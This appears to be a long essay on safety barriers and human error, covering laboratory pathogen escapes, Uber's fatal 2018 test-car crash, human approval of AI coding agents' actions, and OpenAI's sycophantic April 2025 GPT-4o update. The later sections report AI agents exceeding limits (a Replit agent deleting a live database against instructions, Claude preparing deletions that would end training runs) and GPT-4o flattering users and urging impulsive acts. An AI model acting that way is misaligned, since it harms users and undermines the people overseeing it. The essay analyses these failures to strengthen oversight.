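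The nurse's doctors diagnosed a lung infection, then suspected tuberculosis, then settled on severe pneumonia. They asked about contact with SARS patients and found none, because nobody had diagnosed the student with SARS. The official definition of a suspected case required such contact or travel to an affected area, which made the first cases of a new outbreak very hard to recognise. The doctors suspected SARS only on 19 April, after the nurse's mother and aunt had also fallen ill. A blood test supported the diagnosis two days later, by which time the student's mother had died.

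There were 11 cases in total: four laboratory workers, two people infected by the student, and five infected by the nurse (three relatives and two patients in her ward). Many accounts give nine because they leave out the two workers who fell ill in February. Officials quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui, the student's home province, and the outbreak ended within a month. According to Jia, several officials lost their posts.

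Investigators considered the untested virus the most likely source because all the infected workers came from the general laboratory, the timing fitted, and viral genetic material from the student's mother closely matched the strain used there. In a statement in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons for Global* (2004), WHO added that other explanations could not be fully excluded.

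A failed inactivation is an unusual common-cause failure, because the mistaken belief that the virus is dead defeats several barriers. The BSL-3 laboratory's filters and cabinets may all have been working, but they could not protect anyone once staff took the tube somewhere without them. The same belief also removed the later barriers, since a worker who thinks the virus is dead has little reason to suspect it as the cause of a fever or mention it to a doctor.

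### Atlanta, 2014: a sterility check read too early

Ten years later, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta made a similar mistake with anthrax. Its staff wanted to know whether a faster machine could identify dangerous bacteria from their proteins. In its own report, the CDC (2014) traced the error to a procedure borrowed from another of its laboratories, where it had reliably killed *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. The scientist who prepared the samples assumed the procedure would also kill anthrax, which, unlike *Brucella*, forms spores, dormant cells that resist chemicals.

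As a check, scientists spread some of the treated material on a plate of nutrients and waited to see whether anything grew. The other laboratory waited 48 hours, but its written instructions did not cover this step. After a telephone conversation, the scientist in the anthrax laboratory understood that 24 hours was enough. Nothing had grown on the plates after 24 hours, so the scientist moved the samples to BSL-2 laboratories.

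The scientist then meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the autoclave door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, on 13 June 2014, a colleague took them out and found anthrax growing on one. The CDC acknowledged that if the plates had gone into the autoclave as planned, nobody would have discovered the mistake.

The CDC was not sure that even the full 48-hour wait would have been enough for growth to show, because the treatment had damaged the bacteria, and chemicals carried over onto the plate could also have slowed their growth. The check was therefore weak even when staff did it properly. In later experiments, the full treatment killed all the ordinary anthrax cells, but about 4 in 50,000 spores could still grow. If a tube holds four live spores and a scientist spreads a tenth of its contents on a plate, there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴)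 that the plate receives none of them and stays clear no matter how long staff wait.

About 75 employees received medical monitoring or antibiotics, according to Infection Control Today's *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014). None fell ill, and the CDC thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax.

The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. It then introduced new checks and required the head scientist to sign for each shipment, but only for DNA samples. Staff did not follow these steps in 2014 because the samples contained proteins. The scientist knew that colleagues always filtered anthrax DNA before it left the BSL-3 laboratory, but assumed that proteins did not need filtering because the borrowed procedure did not mention it. At least two published papers on the new method said that they did. A harmless strain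 of anthrax would also have worked for the experiment.

*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) cites a government finding that a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing it was dead.

### Lanzhou, 2019

The largest recent escape happened when waste treatment failed at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, that grew *Brucella* bacteria in bulk. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the plant used expired disinfectant, and that the bacteria escaped into the air and infected both staff and people living nearby. By 30 November 2020, the city's health commission had counted 10,528 cases. *Brucella* rarely passes between people, so the number of cases reflects how much the plant released and how many people breathed it in.

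### How much of this is human error

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) documents 309 infections of laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, including those at Pirbright, Beijing, Atlanta and Lanzhou. The cases come from a search of journals, databases and news reports. Klotz, a critic of research on dangerous flu viruses, analysed two sets of American incident reports, one from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, and the other from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

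| Data | Period | Number | Share due to human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksell and colleagues, infections worldwide | 2000–2021 | 309 | 69.3% ("procedural errors") |
| Klotz, Select Agent Program incidents | 2009–2015 | 749 | 79.3% |
| Klotz, NIH incidents | 2004–2017 | 128 | 67.2% |

The three similar figures measure different things. Klotz counts needle injuries, spills and animal bites as human error, while Blacksell and colleagues list them separately. The worldwide figure also depends heavily on one germ. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounts for 154 of the 309 infections, including 109 in a single American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 150 of the 154 to procedural errors. Without *Salmonella* Typhimurium, the worldwide figure falls to about 41% (64 of 155).

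The categories also record only the nearest cause. Blacksell and colleagues class Pirbright as an engineering failure, which is correct about the pipe but omits the years in which managers and officials failed to replace it. The figures show that better walls and filters alone would not prevent most incidents, but they are weaker evidence on whether the remedy is training, better procedures or fewer experiments. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent tracers in which people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps when transferring liquids, depending partly on experience. Training can therefore help a good deal, but even at the lowest of these rates, errors would be regular in a busy laboratory.

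### The missing denominator

Judging how dangerous laboratories are requires dividing the number of accidents by the number of opportunities for them, which nobody knows. No complete international register of high-level laboratories exists. Garbuglia and colleagues found counts of BSL-4 laboratories ranging from 43 to 110, and they cite an estimate of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Even a complete register would not show how many hours people worked in the laboratories or how many samples they handled.

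American data come closest to giving a rate of releases. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, a category that includes any exposure of a worker, and it had approved 8,902 people to handle the agents. Dividing the first number by the second, to get about three releases a year for every 100 people, would be misleading because many reports come from laboratories outside the programme, such as hospitals that find a dangerous germ in a patient's sample, and the 8,902 does not include their staff. In 2018 these outside laboratories sent in 127 of the 193 reports, according to official figures published by Judicial Watch.

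The number of accidents is also uncertain. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report them. A worker who catches a common disease may never learn whether it came from the laboratory or from a neighbour. Published reports can miss many infections. In Canada, Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in almost 22 years, while El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, described nine in six years, about eleven times as many per year.

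In a newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) counted 712 infections worldwide between 2000 and 2024, compared with the earlier count of 309. The three extra years can hardly explain the whole increase, so part of it probably comes from a wider search. They also concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported, which is another reason to be cautious about any precise figure for the share caused by human error.

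### Why one failure can be enough

A barrier that stops 99.99% of the heat or radiation from a reactor is usually enough, because the rest is too weak to do much harm, but a germ can multiply from the 0.01% that gets through. Spratt cites a measurement for the Pirbright strain that a dose of 12.5 infectious units, each the smallest amount that can infect sensitive cells in a dish, infected half of the cattle that inhaled it.

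Once a disease spreads, the size of the original leak hardly matters. If each infected person infects two others on average, one case leads to two new cases, then four, and 1,024 in the tenth round. Most escapes do not get that far, because the first few people may happen to infect nobody. To see how much luck can matter, suppose that 80% of infected people infect nobody and 20% infect ten others, so the average is still two. Let *q* be the chance that a chain of infections starting from one person dies out by itself.

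- With a chance of 0.8, the first person infects nobody and the chain ends.
- With a chance of 0.2, the first person infects ten others. The chain then ends only if all ten new chains end, which has a chance of *q*¹⁰.

Together these give *q* = 0.8 + 0.2*q*¹⁰, and the relevant solution, the smallest, is about 0.83. A single infected worker therefore has about a 17% chance of starting an epidemic that does not die out by itself. Three such escapes have about a 57% chance (0.83³) of all ending harmlessly, and people could easily take that outcome as proof that escapes are not very dangerous, much as NASA's managers trusted the shuttle's safe landings. With a fourth escape, the chance of at least one epidemic rises above 50%.

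Because cases multiply, delay also makes an outbreak harder to contain. If cases double in each round of infection, officials who notice an outbreak one round later face twice as many new cases and have many more contacts to trace. Officials in Beijing showed that an escape can still be contained after it has begun to spread, but they had to quarantine 862 people because of a few tubes of virus. That disease made its victims visibly ill, and officials would have much more trouble with a germ that spreads before people feel sick.

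### Estimates of the risk and the case against them

Klotz is most concerned about flu viruses that scientists have altered to spread through the air between mammals. He estimates a 20% chance that at least one of ten laboratories doing such work would release a virus into the community within ten years. That is about one release per 450 laboratory-years (1 − 0.8^(1/100) is about 0.0022). He puts the chance that a release would start a pandemic at about 15%, drawing on two groups of researchers whose estimates range from 5% to 20%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 3% chance per decade of a pandemic from these ten laboratories.

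*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that many experts consider escapes unlikely where regulation is well developed and strongly enforced. The American record supports them. The Federal Select Agent Program says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has reportedly fallen ill because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, of which 11 involved an infected worker, and none of the 11 passed the disease on. Laboratories that handle altered flu viruses also take extra precautions. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam, for example, admits only experienced, extensively trained staff, who work in pairs when they handle animals.

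The clean record among the public is less reassuring for flu than it looks. The germs that most laboratories in the programme have registered include *Brucella*, anthrax and the bacterium that causes tularaemia. These rarely or never spread from person to person, so an infected worker who goes home is very unlikely to start an outbreak, however careless the laboratory was. Klotz counts such a worker as a release even if nobody else falls ill, so the clean record does not contradict his estimate.

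His estimate has weaknesses too. It assumes that error rates are mostly the same whatever the germ and the biosafety level, so that data from ordinary work can be applied to work with altered flu viruses. He also says the NIH data imply a release probability five to ten times higher than his other source does, which, applied to the yearly rate, would raise the 20% to between 67% and 89%. The results from these two sets of American reports differ too much for his method to support a precise figure.

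The sceptics are probably right that nobody should quote the 20% as a measured risk. But even if the true risk were a tenth of Klotz's estimate, the ten laboratories would still have about a 0.3% chance per decade of starting a pandemic, which is high for an accident that could kill millions. His proposed remedy, which does not depend much on the exact number, is to restrict the work to laboratories where staff stay inside until they are known to be uninfected. This would add a barrier between a worker becoming infected and the disease starting to spread.

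### Changes in 2025 and 2026

A US proposal in the Federal Register (2024) addressed weaknesses that these cases exposed. It included provisions on verifying that laboratories work as designed and on systems for decontaminating liquid waste, the weak point at Pirbright. It also proposed removing three species of *Brucella* from the list of regulated agents. A final rule from the US health department (HHS), *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), updated the list from 16 January 2025. Such updates make it harder to compare years, because removing a widely held germ can reduce the number of reported releases without making any laboratory safer.

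In September 2026 the CDC asked for comments on a standard form for reporting dangerous agents found in places not registered to hold them. One such discovery was in 2014, when staff at a government site in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room. The Federal Select Agent Program has also become slower to report its inspection findings, issuing 88% of its final reports on time in 2025, down from 100% in 2024.

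No binding international system of oversight exists. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a voluntary standard, ISO 35001, which covers risk assessment, training and incident reporting, but few laboratories use it and it does not fully cover the buildings. They propose an independent international body to audit high-level laboratories. Many governments may not want to give such a body the access it would need, especially to military laboratories. With that access, it could also begin to count the laboratories, their staff and their accidents, which would make estimates like Klotz's much easier to test.

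## The Uber test car, 2018: a human supervisor as the last barrier

In a high-level laboratory, a worker's care is one barrier among several. In the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber had removed or weakened most of the other barriers and relied on one person's attention.

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo hit Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The ride-hailing company Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. Newsday (2023) called the crash the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates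 transport accidents in the United States.

### Less than six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software then classified each object and predicted where it would go. Herzberg's classification kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
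|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
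| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked Herzberg until the crash. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that had never moved. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

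With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was expected to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The engineers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

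The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Because of this limit, even if the car had begun to brake as soon as it recognised the emergency, about 22 metres from Herzberg, it would still have hit her at around 35 mph, according to a rough calculation from the board's figures. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives about 24 mph.

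### The barriers that Uber removed

The Volvo came from the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. This system switched off whenever Uber's was driving, because the two used the same radar frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

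Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. The second operator could have spotted hazards and would have reminded the driver to pay attention.

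A camera filmed each operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone ban and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars.

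Uber had a reason for each technical choice, and the NTSB accepted that a momentary delay in braking could be reasonable in an experimental system. But delaying braking, disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking and using a single operator all relied on that operator watching the road. Her inattention was therefore a common cause of failure, because nothing else would stop the car in time if she looked away.

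### Cause and blame

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On an earlier lap of the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Before the crash she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its records showed no activity at the time. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

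The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. (The central strip had a brick path that looked like a walkway, beside signs that forbade crossing. The city later replaced the path with rocks.)

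By law, the board does not assign blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Scripps News reported that the plea agreement provided for reducing the offence to a misdemeanour.

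The board, like the first investigators of Chernobyl, put the last person to act at the top of its list. But unlike the Chernobyl crew, Vasquez knew the rule she was breaking and the reason for it, and the danger of a safety driver watching television was obvious before the crash.

The board also called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If so, Uber should have expected it from some of its 254 operators in Tempe, especially after catching 18 people with their phones. The criminal case dealt with Vasquez's conduct, but her guilt would not make Uber's plan reasonable. The plan worked only if hundreds of people stayed alert through thousands of dull hours, so it would have been just as fragile with another driver.

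### Why people are bad at watching machines

Automation complacency is the decline in attention that occurs when a person supervises a machine that usually works. The Therac-25's operators became habituated because they saw too many warnings, but complacency can develop without any. According to the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

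Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist in London who studied the control of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation puts people in this position. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong, both of which are harder than they sound.

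A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, yet a person must judge whether it is working properly. That person may have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which requires skills that fade without practice and knowledge of what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that workers who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state, while Vasquez had one second to grasp the situation and react.

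Much of this research builds on an experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals on long watches. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

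Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's results don't support a claim that strong, since his volunteers still caught nearly three quarters of the jumps at the end. But the jumps came every two and a half minutes on average, and a safety driver may wait weeks for a dangerous situation. Vasquez's attention also does not seem to have faded during the trip, because the show was already playing when she set out. Her inattention more likely came from months of supervising a car that usually drove well than from one tiring half-hour.

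For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Uber had instead delayed the automatic response in the last second and relied on a person.

### Cars without a supervisor

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put two people in each car. A camera monitored the driver, and a chime sounded if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the braking delay and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company sold its self-driving unit two years later.

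Other companies have since removed the supervisor from the driver's seat. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi service, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers were assessing their own company's product, and the distance was too short to compare death rates reliably, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed.

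In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next year. Waymo's results suggest that a good enough automatic system can do without a human supervisor in the driver's seat, but the Cruise crash shows that removing the supervisor does not make a car safe.

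### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many people who use AI agents now have a job like Vasquez's. A coding agent often asks for permission before it edits files or runs commands on the user's computer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. To test how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in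 a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, because they worked in a test environment. In another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise a simulated day in which an agent sometimes went beyond what they wanted. When they had to decide on each action separately, they approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. That is a high failure rate for a barrier, but much lower than the 86% in Anthropic's study.

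By Anthropic's figures, a person would also have added little as a second barrier behind the automated check, which missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116, whereas about 16 would be expected if people's mistakes were independent of the software's. The software also noticed most of the dangers that people noticed, so adding the person would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

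Supervisors also often fail to realise that they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, and the researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a coding agent can fail by producing plausible code with a hidden defect.

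Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. But 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One developer complained in an interview that checking everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

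Some users remove the human barrier by turning off permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that disables all of these requests, and calls the setting unsafe in most situations. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests disabled.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. He later recovered the data. No interlock had enforced his instruction, and Replit afterwards separated development databases from live ones. Anthropic had a near miss when Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of its computing system and prepared deletions that would have ended large training runs. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

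Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies here too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person who approves an agent's steps must judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of the whole plan. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39.1% and beginners 16.7%. These figures are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If programmers lose their skills by delegating work, as one interviewee felt was happening, practice in using agents may not make up for it.

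### When supervision works

People supervise better when they have fewer and more important decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. Users may reject some plans because of taste rather than a mistake, but the rejections show that they do not approve everything automatically. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

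*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this with two imaginary safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second provides more supervision, but it wears the reviewer out, so a dangerous request is likely to get through. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how good the selection has to be. If reviewers catch 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, they will catch more from a short list than from a complete one as long as the short list contains at least 30% of the dangerous commands (5 divided by 17).

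Choosing which actions a person reviews can also go wrong. In the experiment with the simulated day, some participants wrote rules in advance about which actions the agent could take without asking. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action. Those who wrote rules saw a different mix of requests, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference. But in the first group of participants, those who wrote rules also blocked a smaller share of all excessive actions, by 25 percentage points. Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

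Feedback seems to help more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had really performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Practice with the task may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with trust returning quickly once a machine works again.

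Experienced users may learn to supervise AI agents differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This could be a sensible way to divide their effort if they interrupt at the right moments.

Training alone is unlikely to be enough. Vasquez had completed Uber's three-week course, which included practice with dummies that crossed the road away from crosswalks. But she had no safeguard to detect when she stopped watching, such as a colleague beside her or the chime that Uber installed after the crash.

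## The GPT-4o update, 2025: a release that passed its tests

Unlike Uber's test car, whose only supervisor was not watching, the AI company OpenAI's April 2025 update to its chatbot ChatGPT was checked by several people. Some of them noticed a problem, but the company's figures looked good and it released the update anyway.

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI began to roll out a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives an example. A user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed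 with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday 28 April.

### What each stage measured

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. Engineers routinely tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and reviewed the result. In April they made many candidate versions of the next update and tried a handful of the best on real users. Staff called the winner HH.

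| Stage | What it measured | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
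| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The main safety evaluations focused on users with bad intentions, so they did not cover a well-meaning user with a bad plan. OpenAI tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those tests mainly to track progress rather than to block a release. Its research on users' emotional reliance was not yet part of the process.

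OpenAI had nevertheless thought of the danger of sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, had "an entire section" against sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. A test suite can therefore miss failures that people have already thought of. Someone must turn each concern into a test, and the company must be willing to stop a release when the result is bad.

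### A favourable number against a vague warning

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if nobody put the discussion into a formal report. If the employees are right, though, the company overrode a specific warning rather than just a feeling that something was wrong.

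OpenAI chose to release the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The testers had no figures to weigh against those from the trial, just as the engineers could not quantify their concern before the *Challenger* launch.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers may well dislike something about most updates, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. But the trial was a poor test for this fault, because it measured popularity and people like flattery, so a flattering model should do well. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that sycophancy made users trust and rely on a model more.

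As an invented example, suppose one update in ten is too flattering, and 90% of these pass the user trial, compared with 60% of sound updates.

- Before the trial, the odds that an update is too flattering are 1 to 9.
- A pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, to 1 to 6, or about a 14% chance.
- If testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates but only 20% of sound ones, their unease triples the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

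On these figures, passing the trial slightly raises the probability that the update flatters users, and the testers' unease is the only evidence that points to the fault. A one in three chance of that fault would justify a few days' delay to look more closely, especially as the update was not urgent.

The return rate was also a doubtful measure of quality. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the study does not show that heavy use harmed them. But it was a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that a model was good for people.

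### How the flattery got in

OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

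To see how small changes can combine, imagine two answers to somebody with a bad business plan. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight the ratings get:

| Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
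| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Suppose the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 10 percentage points. Engineers who test each change alone will find that training still favours the frank answer, but with both changes it favours flattery. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The real update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data.

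OpenAI presented this explanation as an "early assessment". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, found that post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a technical outage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. These accounts agree that user feedback played a part, but none describes the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the new signal. The signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the previous version, from March, was sycophantic too.

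### Rollback as a barrier

OpenAI argues that evaluations will never catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. On this view, the ability to withdraw a model quickly is itself a barrier, though nobody can withdraw an escaped germ in the same way. OpenAI decided to act on Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

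OpenAI rolled back to the March version, known internally as GG, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

A rollback also cannot undo harm done before anyone notices the fault. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the update reached all of them within two days. OpenAI found out quickly because users complained in public about obvious flattery. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT endorses is less likely to complain, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

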